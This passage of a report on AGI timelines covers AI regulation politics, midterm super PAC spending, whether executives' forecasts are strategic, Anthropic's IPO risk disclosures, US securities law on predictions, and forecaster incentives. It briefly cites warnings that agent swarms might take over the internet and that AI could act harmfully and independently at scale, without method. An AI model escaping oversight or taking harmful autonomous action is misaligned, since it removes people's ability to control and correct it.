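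The other obstacle is the bill's concession to the industry. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill that would introduce independent checks on the largest developers but suspend state laws on AI development for three years. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad suspension of state laws. A short timeline makes this trade harder to accept. If AGI is two years away and the federal checks turn out to be weak, the suspension could cover the whole period that matters, whereas it would be a small concession if AGI is 25 years away.

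### Long timelines, for and against regulation

In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. He argued that the best models from several companies were instead performing about equally well. Sacks was a leading opponent of state AI regulation, and an order against state laws followed in December, though his post didn't call for a particular law.

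Sacks was right that the companies were close together, closer than *AI 2027* had predicted. But he was wrong to treat its forecast of a rapid takeoff as a failure, because *AI 2027* had not predicted one before 2027. A close race isn't necessarily safe, since it gives each company more reason to take fewer precautions. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, but they still ask governments to make society more resilient, for example by improving cybersecurity, and to deal with harms such as discrimination, lost jobs and concentrated power. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because that would concentrate power further and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences.

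It is hard to trace any law to their essay, but its influence is easier to see in other people's arguments. Sarma and colleagues, for example, cite it for the point that a dangerous ability in a laboratory may not help attackers much if they face other obstacles in the real world.

### What the companies and their backers spend

US companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Their backers spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections, mainly through two networks of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

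Leading the Future wants light national regulation, and its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules and has Anthropic's support. Sledge (2026) analysed both groups' Federal Election Commission filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives his main figures. The groups' own totals are larger and appear in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

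| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks' spending on primaries | $50.7 million | Official filings |
| Part of that spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million | Official filings |
| Leading the Future's general election spending to 26 October | $7.4 million | Official filings |
| Money raised by Leading the Future's main committee in 2025 | $50.3 million | Official filing |
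| Money raised by its whole network in the same period | $125 million | Its own count |
| Public First's spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | Its own count |

The filings don't cover everything. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Sledge also found that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog says routing the money this way broke disclosure rules.

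These sums are good evidence that the donors care who writes the rules for AI, but poor evidence of when anyone expects AGI. Brockman and Amodei have two of the shortest timelines in the industry, yet they funded opposite sides of the same primary. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost that primary. By NDTV Profit's figures, Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

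Win rates don't measure influence either. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 48 ran in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future and a closely linked committee. It was a very good year for Democrats, so her defeat doesn't prove that the money hurt her.

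Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. He welcomed reporters to the AGI era that same month, so he is unlikely to have cancelled because he expected AGI to take longer. By then, AI had become unpopular enough that the industry's money could embarrass a candidate.

### Does hearing a shorter timeline change people's views?

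Lobbyists who cite an early date presumably think it helps their case. In a March 2024 experiment reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether such dates sway the public. Some of the 2,440 American adults in the study read a short text in which experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while others saw no such forecast. All were then asked about job losses and about policies such as retraining and a basic income.

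An early date made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to AI, but it didn't meaningfully change when they expected the losses or how much they supported the policies. With four groups of 610 people each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, which is about eight percentage points for a policy that half the public supports. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of three or four points, which might be enough to decide a close vote.

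People who read one paragraph may also react differently from people who hear the same warning for months. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But voters had spent that year hearing about data centres, electricity bills and cyberattacks as well as AGI, so we can't tell how much the forecasts contributed to that view.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on legislators or civil servants, who matter more for most of the requests in this section. They might respond more strongly than voters because they have to decide which problem to work on first, or less strongly because they have heard many lobbyists predict that something urgent was about to happen.

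### Are the claims strategic?

Many people suspect that AI leaders choose their dates to suit their interests. Warning that a company's product may be too powerful can also advertise it. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's September essay, though he takes the essay at face value himself. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already submitted confidential draft papers for a share offering.

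Private documents would be the best test of whether companies exaggerate their timelines. If executives told the public to expect AGI in 2027 but told their boards to expect it in 2045, that would prove the exaggeration. The little evidence available suggests otherwise. Anthropic's private risk report put the acceleration of its research slightly closer to its threshold than the public version did, so the public version was the more modest one. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email, which became public through their lawsuit, suggests he sincerely believed AI was important, but it doesn't give a date for AGI.

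Consistency over time is easier to check. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast a date of late 2026 or 2027. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, according to Fortune (2026), so the end of his range hardly moved. Over the same period, his requests changed from building power plants faster to slowing AI down. This is some evidence that he didn't invent the dates to suit his requests, although a forecast of very soon could support almost any request.

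Altman's requests have changed more. He asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI, told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and in 2026 agreed that companies needed to slow down. When he wanted less regulation in 2025, he didn't move his AGI dates later. This is a reason to be more suspicious of the policies he attaches to his timeline than of the timeline itself.

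When a leader claims to expect dangerous AI soon, acting on that claim at a large sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than making statements. Suppose a sincere leader has a 40% chance of taking such an action and a pretender has a 10% chance. The action then raises the odds that the leader is sincere by a factor of four. If sincere leaders give warnings 90% of the time and pretenders 80%, a warning raises those odds by a factor of only about 1.1.

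By this standard, letting METR's researchers in counts for something, because Anthropic risked an embarrassing report. Supporting an industry-wide slowdown counts for less, because although it would cost Anthropic and OpenAI some revenue, it could also protect their lead over everyone else. The researcher Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic, which according to NDTV was before his shares had vested. Ma reports that he then said on television that he expected AI's abilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. His sacrifice is evidence that he believes this, but he could still be wrong about the timing.

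A motive to make a claim doesn't make it false. If Amodei would predict AGI by 2027 whether or not he believed it, his prediction isn't evidence, and we should keep our earlier estimate rather than move to a later date. The same applies to sceptics, since an official who opposes regulation or an investor who wants to avoid it has a motive to say that AGI is far away. These motives are a reason to look at benchmark results, revenue and METR's measurements, which don't depend on what anyone gains by predicting a particular date.

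### Planning by triggers and scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures without first settling when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would be very serious.

Sarma and colleagues partly accept the argument that governments should always plan for the shortest timeline because being unprepared is worse than preparing too early, but they warn that it can justify almost any precaution. Early rules can also favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions this prevents. They would prioritise measures that are useful on any timeline, such as having officials who understand the technology and being able to test new models. For other policies, they match the timing of each to a different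 kind of evidence.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests reveal a dangerous ability, before release | The danger begins when the model exists, not when customers can buy it |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously | These take years, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Governments can measure these, but must set up the support in advance |

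Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects by itself, but they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and policy changed little each time. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances.

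The same history could support the opposite conclusion. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had committed to doing anything when AI passed those exams. A reasonable compromise would be for a government to commit in advance to making a decision, without specifying what it would decide. If an independent evaluator confirmed that AI had passed the threshold, ministers would have 60 days to change the policy or explain publicly why they hadn't.

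People with very different timelines can agree on some policies. In a joint statement in November 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both supported transparency and auditing for AI companies, and better government tracking of what the companies are doing.

Sarma and colleagues admit that their approach works badly if AGI is only a year or two away. That makes testing capacity the most urgent part of the approach. A government that waits for a trigger before it starts hiring evaluators must rely on the companies to tell it when the trigger has been reached.

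## How do companies present AGI to the public and to investors?

An executive who gives a wrong AGI date on a podcast risks embarrassment, but if her company puts the same date in a prospectus, investors might sue. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, a month after Dario Amodei warned that AI might be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months. Readers can therefore compare what the company told the public with what it told investors.

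### How expectations attract money

The sociologist Harro van Lente described in *Promising Technology* (1993) how a promise becomes an obligation. Researchers claim that a technology could be valuable. If funders accept the claim, they set aside money and turn the researchers' speculation into targets that the researchers then have to meet. Rivals start similar work because they can't be sure the promise is empty.

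In a later study with Arie Rip, van Lente followed the rise of membrane technology. Researchers had worked separately on filters for uses such as desalination and kidney dialysis until advocates began presenting these as one promising field. Funding followed, and the field formed partly because people had talked as though it already existed. People use the term AGI similarly when they describe chatbots, coding tools and robots as steps towards one goal. An investor who believes that goal is achievable may fund a product that loses money.

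*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) reviews research on expectations about technology. It focuses more on what people do because of their expectations, such as joining a project or choosing a career, than on whether those expectations are accurate. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie adds that the people who make a technology are often less sure of it than those who are committed to it without helping to make it. AI doesn't fit this pattern very well, since Field and colleagues found company researchers less sceptical of explosive growth than academics. But company researchers often own shares in their employer, so they are investors as well as makers.

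A fashionable label can raise the price investors pay for a company. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that switched to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and companies with little internet business gained about as much as the others. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reported that European start-ups classed as AI companies raised 15–50% more per funding round than other software companies. The firm found no evidence that AI was important to the products of 40% of these start-ups. Investors may have had good reasons to pay more for the other 60%, so the label probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

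Neither study measured the effect of an AGI date, which would be hard to separate from other news. OpenAI's recent fundraising suggests that talk of AGI doesn't guarantee funding. In September 2026, the month its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime, technology shares had fallen and OpenAI had paused training over safety incidents, so investors may have been reacting to those events instead.

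### What Anthropic told the public and its investors

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A company must file a registration statement before it first sells shares to the public. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

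The table compares statements made to the public with statements made to investors. The public statements come from Amodei's September warning, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Fortune (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* and Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Nolan also quotes the S-1 filing, as does Boston 25 News. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* covers an amendment to the filing. The last entry is Mowshowitz's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

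| Subject | In public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI writing code | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | Claude writes "a large and growing share of our code" |
| AI building AI | Co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60%+ chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 | Anthropic may soon reach its threshold for sharply faster AI-driven progress |
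| Loss of control | A swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6–12 months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Slowing down | "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" | Only if the whole industry does |

The passages these reports quote from the filing give no year for AGI or for AI that builds its own successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* describes a September draft in which Anthropic defined "Powerful AI" as AI that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and can run for weeks with little or no human help. Anthropic had told the White House to expect very similar technology as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

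Anthropic comes closest to giving a date in an amendment of 2 November, which uses the word "soon". In the same amendment, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had failed to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened. It added that none of its current models had crossed the threshold, though UA.News reports that it was still evaluating the data.

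The public and investor statements are compatible. Clark was estimating whether an AI would train its successor at all, safely or not. Anthropic told investors that it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude do this safely without meaningful human oversight. If both are right, some company will probably be letting an AI train its successor by the end of 2028, which Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to do safely.

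The two statements about slowing down are harder to reconcile. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised in a message that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He may have meant that Anthropic would delay a particular model that failed its tests, but would slow its research in general only if its rivals did too. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, so its directors have some legal room to do either.

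Readers disagreed about how strong Anthropic's warnings were. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, objected that Anthropic wanted investors' money to build more autonomous AI while admitting that safety measures might not keep up. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal company. Both views are reasonable, because the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but milder than what Amodei says elsewhere, where he gives a probability of 10–25% instead of the filing's unquantified "could".

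Amodei explained his public tone in a 2025 interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, saying that as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly". In a prospectus, by contrast, the SEC requires companies to describe the main risks to an investment, and the warnings help protect them from lawsuits, so readers can't tell from a long list of risks which ones the company expects.

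Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If he is right, people who bought the shares were betting on a timeline even though nobody had given them a date. Anthropic disclosed about $900.9 billion in commitments for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. At its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, the company would need more than 13 years of revenue to cover the total. It therefore has to grow quickly, but ordinary customers could provide that growth without AGI.

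The warnings didn't deter investors. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, above its planned range, and raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50 and then fell to about $99, according to *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026). Investors may still have taken the risk of extinction seriously, since extinction would wipe out every other investment too and so gives them no reason to prefer another company's shares.

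Outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison for OpenAI because it filed its draft confidentially in June. It said it might wait to list because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Altman signalled in September that OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

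### When US law protects a prediction

Share buyers have their strongest legal rights over what a company writes in its registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue if the statement contained an untrue claim about an important fact, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Damages can't exceed the fall from the offer price, so buyers could claim up to $980 million in total for every dollar that Anthropic's shares had dropped below $83. Anthropic would not have to pay for any part of the fall that it could prove had another cause.

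Investors who sue over podcasts, essays and most other statements rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They must prove that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

In 1995, Congress gave companies extra legal protection for forward-looking statements, which include revenue projections, management's plans for future products, and the assumptions behind them. A company's statement that "we plan to build AGI by 2028" clearly qualifies. A prediction that somebody will build AGI by 2028 arguably qualifies only if the company's own plans or projections depend on it.

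This protection is called a safe harbour, and a company can qualify for it in two main ways. It can label a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about the specific things that could make it wrong. The statement is also protected if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false, and proving recklessness isn't enough. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, adequate warnings protect a forecast even if the speaker didn't believe it. An executive on a podcast can rely on written warnings too, but she has to tell listeners that she is making a forward-looking statement, that results could differ materially, and where to find the warnings.

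Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering from the safe harbour, so Anthropic can't use it for its prospectus. Companies that don't yet file public reports, such as OpenAI, can't use it at all. The safe harbour also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own cases.

Companies selling shares for the first time can still use an older rule developed by judges, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In 1993 the Third Circuit rejected a suit by buyers of bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it also warned that the casino had no operating history and that nobody had run one of that size in Atlantic City. The judges held that no reasonable investor could have relied on the optimistic sentence alone. They added that vague, general warnings would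 not have been enough.

Warning investors that something might happen doesn't protect a company if it has already happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the firm Cambridge Analytica already had. This gives Anthropic a legal reason to admit that it has overlooked accelerations, rather than warn only that it might overlook them in future.

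Judges also dismiss legal claims over vague optimism, which they call puffery. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit treated a company's statement that its employee relations were good as puffery, because investors know to discount such remarks and nobody could measure whether it was true. Courts would very probably treat "age of miracles", a phrase from Anthropic's prospectus quoted in *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), the same way.

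Companies often phrase predictions as beliefs. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when a stated belief can mislead investors. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that an honest opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it supports the opinion with a false fact. It can also be liable for leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

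Anthropic's claim that no current model had crossed its threshold is probably an opinion of this kind, because it depends on how the company does the calculation. Buyers would have a case only if Anthropic had left out something that seriously undermined the claim. Anthropic told them that its evaluation wasn't finished, and METR published its own estimate of the acceleration two weeks before trading began.

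### Tesla's self-driving dates

No court seems to have ruled on an AGI date, but several have considered Tesla's predictions. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small paid robotaxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor safety.

Tesla shareholders sued the company in 2023 over years of statements about self-driving. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed their complaint in September 2024. She held that Tesla wasn't liable for many of the statements because they concerned future plans, and that the shareholders hadn't adequately shown that others were false or that Elon Musk knew they were.

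In 2021, the Ninth Circuit had ruled for Tesla in a case about a different goal, building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla had told investors it was on track, but shareholders alleged that its managers knew it was far behind. The judges treated "on track" as part of the protected forecast, because anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable. They would not have protected a concrete false claim about what the factory had already done. If OpenAI goes public and later tells investors that it is on track for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, this ruling would help it.

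Tesla's customers have got further by suing over a statement about its existing cars. From 2016, Tesla's website told buyers that new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let fraud claims based on such statements proceed, and in August 2025 she allowed California buyers to sue as a group. Both rulings applied consumer law, and neither decided whether Tesla was liable. Anyone can test the hardware claim by examining a car Tesla has already sold, unlike the forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020, which nobody could disprove in 2019.

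### The SEC's cases about AI

The SEC has also concentrated on claims about present facts. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000. One, Delphia, had told clients that its AI used their data to choose investments, when it had no such system. The other, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a product that took drive-through orders. Presto said its AI eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand,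 and the automation rate was effectively zero.

Investigators could settle each of these cases by checking what the company's software did on a given day. To bring a similar case over a predicted date for AGI, the SEC would need evidence of what the speaker believed or knew at the time, such as internal emails, because a missed date alone would not prove that anyone had lied.

### Three sentences about AGI

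Suppose an AI company's chief executive makes three claims in the prospectus for its first share sale and repeats them on a podcast a year after the company lists.

| Claim | In the prospectus | On the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI will change everything sooner than people think." | Too vague to create liability | The same |
| "We expect to build AGI by the end of 2028." | No safe harbour; liability if the opinion is insincere or leaves out important facts about its basis, unless specific warnings protect it | Safe harbour unless investors prove she knew it was false; with the right warnings, perhaps even then |
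| "Our AI already does most of our research without human help." | Liability if it is untrue and important to investors, even if it was an honest mistake | Liability if it is untrue and she knew or was reckless |

The second claim is legally risky if the company's own researchers gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2028. "We expect" suggests that the company thinks AGI is more likely than not, and an investor would assume that its research supported this. If the company left the 10% estimate out of its prospectus, buyers could argue under *Omnicare* that it had misled them. Disclosing the estimate would greatly reduce this risk. The risk would also be fairly low if the researchers had estimated 60% and AGI did not arrive by 2028.

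The third claim is the most likely to create liability and the most similar to what AI companies now publish about themselves. Its weak point is the phrase "without human help". OpenAI avoided that problem in September by disclosing how often people had to help its agents.

A court might treat "We have built AGI" as opinion or puffery if the company had never defined AGI, even though the sentence sounds like a statement of present fact. If the company had defined the term in its prospectus, investors could check the claim against that definition. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague terms, which also make a forecast impossible to score. OpenAI's public charter already defines AGI, so if the company told investors in 2027 that it had built AGI, they could ask whether its systems outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

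## Can keeping score change what people claim?

Investors can't easily sue an executive who says only that AGI will arrive sooner than people think, and nobody can prove her wrong. If she names a year, she takes on both risks. People who keep public records of forecasts hope that the chance to earn a reputation for accuracy will make those risks worth taking and make her more careful. A record can help readers decide whom to trust even if it doesn't change what she says. Whether it does depends on how much she gains from being accurate compared with what she gains from attention, funding or influence.

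Nobody seems to have tested this on the heads of AI companies. The best evidence comes from economic forecasters, psychology experiments and railway builders.

### When overstating wins

Suppose two forecasters compete for one prize, which goes to whoever gets the better Brier score on a single question, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test this year. One of them believes the chance is 80% and expects her rival to say 90%.

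| What she says | When she wins | Her chance of winning, as she sees it | Her expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | If the event doesn't happen | 20% | 0.16 |
| 95% (overstated) | If the event happens | 80% | 0.18 |

Overstating makes her four times as likely to win and only slightly less accurate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example from which the two beliefs are taken, and also describes a real case. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

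Paying every forecaster according to her own score would remove this incentive, but organisers prefer one big prize because it attracts more publicity. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. In the example, the first forecaster would have a 50.5% chance if she gave her honest forecast of 80% and a 49.4% chance if she said 95%. The advantage of honesty is small, and the prize goes almost at random. With enough unrelated questions, the most accurate forecaster would nearly always win. But questions about AI are usually related, and the lottery doesn't govern press attention, since journalists choose whom to quote.

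Exaggeration can also pay when the forecast is a date. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model a contest among a very large number of forecasters, which the closest one wins. They all start from the same shared view, and each also has some private evidence. An honest forecaster gives her own evidence the weight

τ / (τ + ν)

where τ is the precision of her evidence and ν is the precision of the shared view. In the contest, forecasters settle on a larger weight:

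(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

Suppose the shared view centres on AGI in 2040 and one forecaster's own evidence points to 2030. If her evidence is as precise as the shared view, her honest forecast is 2035, but in the contest she says about 2034. If her evidence is only a quarter as precise, her honest forecast is 2038 but she says 2036, so she exaggerates more when she knows less. Someone whose evidence pointed to 2050 would exaggerate by the same amount towards a later date. Forecasters exaggerate because a small move away from their best guess hardly reduces their chance of being right, but means they share the prize with fewer people if they are right.

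A forecaster who wants to seem well informed, rather than to win a contest, gains by moving towards the shared view if her audience takes forecasts at face value. If her own estimate and the shared view were equally precise, she would say 2037 or 2038 instead of 2035. Once the audience expects this, it stops believing precise numbers, and in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model the forecasts become vague. At the extreme, she might say only that AGI will come sooner than most people think.

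Their main model leaves out partisan forecasters, who gain from what other people do with a forecast. An executive who is raising money or lobbying for chip controls is one of these, and she may care little about how accurate her forecast is.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models firms that pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of being right when few others are. If only publicity counts in the model, forecasters who agree on the probabilities will still make different predictions. Suppose 100 forecasters all give AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, a 50% chance between 2030 and 2045, and a 30% chance later. Twenty will predict the first period, 50 the second and 30 the third, which newspapers will report as disagreement among experts.

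Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly advise their own managers, differed by 0.37 points. Straying further from the consensus didn't make forecasts more accurate, and only one of 38 firms with long records beat the consensus over the whole period. But the press profiled each year's best forecaster and had little reason to mention the worst.

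The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. This suggests that some employers reward boldness, but not that they reward forecasts that suit their business. The finding is only mildly reassuring about AI, because an AI company has a much more direct stake in an AGI date than a carmaker has in the growth rate.

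Some of the exaggeration is probably ordinary overconfidence rather than a response to incentives. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that individual forecasters revise their predictions too much, including people who don't call themselves professionals. Those non-professionals have little publicity to win by exaggerating.

AGI forecasters can benefit from attention even if they are never right. Laster and colleagues call a similar idea the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the desktop card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. A reporter who wants a range of views calls one person who is predictably optimistic and another who is predictably pessimistic, regardless of how accurate they have been. Both can build careers on AGI long before anyone learns who was right.

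### Answering for a forecast

People don't always make better judgements when they have to answer for them. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't help. In his view, people think more self-critically when they respect their audience, don't know what it believes and don't have to defend anything they have already said or done. If they know what it believes, the easiest course is to agree.

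AI executives rarely speak under those conditions. An executive addressing shareholders knows roughly what they hope to hear, and an interviewer who asks about the date she predicted last year invites her to defend it. Forecasting tournaments are better in this respect, because forecasters can't improve their scores by agreeing with the organisers.

Tournaments also provide some of the best evidence that scoring helps. Earlier researchers had warned that people judge worse when they are held accountable for results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Some were held accountable for how they reasoned and others for whether they were right. Accountability for results had benefits over the long run. But these forecasters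 had joined a tournament and could learn from results as questions closed. Someone who forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2035 must wait years for such feedback on that date.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) argues that losing puts pressure on people to admit their mistakes or play them down, and that the pressure grows if they keep losing. It describes two common defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Geoffrey Hinton used the second when he said he had been wrong about the timing of AI in radiology but not the direction. He may be right, and the defence is sometimes fair, but keeping a record puts little pressure on a forecaster who can use it after every miss.

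### Correcting for past overruns

Governments have more power over people who want to build railways than over people who predict when AGI will arrive. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers concluded that honest error couldn't explain such a consistent pattern and that promoters were giving low figures to get approval.

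The UK Treasury responded in 2003 by telling officials to correct explicitly for optimism. The next year, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote guidance for the Department for Transport that set out how much to add to cost estimates, based on past overruns.

| Type of project | Average overrun in the 2002 study | Addition for a 50% risk of overrun | Addition for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
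| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated its cost at £320 million, including contingencies. Reviewers took the basic cost of £255 million and added 57%, which gave £400 million. The plans later changed, and the city opened a single shortened line for £776 million, so even the reviewers' figure was probably too low.

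The correction doesn't depend on promoters being honest, because officials adjust the figure whatever their intent. Promoters can respond by giving an even lower initial figure, or by arguing that their project is unusually well managed and deserves a smaller addition. If many do this, the next set of overruns will be larger, and officials can raise the additions.

Someone could adjust AI forecasts in the same way, but a single correction would make some of them worse. The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, so a reader might stretch a two-year forecast to about three years. But the British additions are based on many completed projects whose estimates were mostly wrong in the same direction, while AI forecasters have often expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much change in people's work.

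The UK's approach also works because the Treasury can refuse funding. Nobody has that power over someone who gives an AGI date on a podcast, but a ministry has some when a company cites a date to ask for subsidies or a change in the law. The ministry could ask for the company's earlier forecasts and their results before deciding how much weight to give the new one.

### Who keeps score on AI

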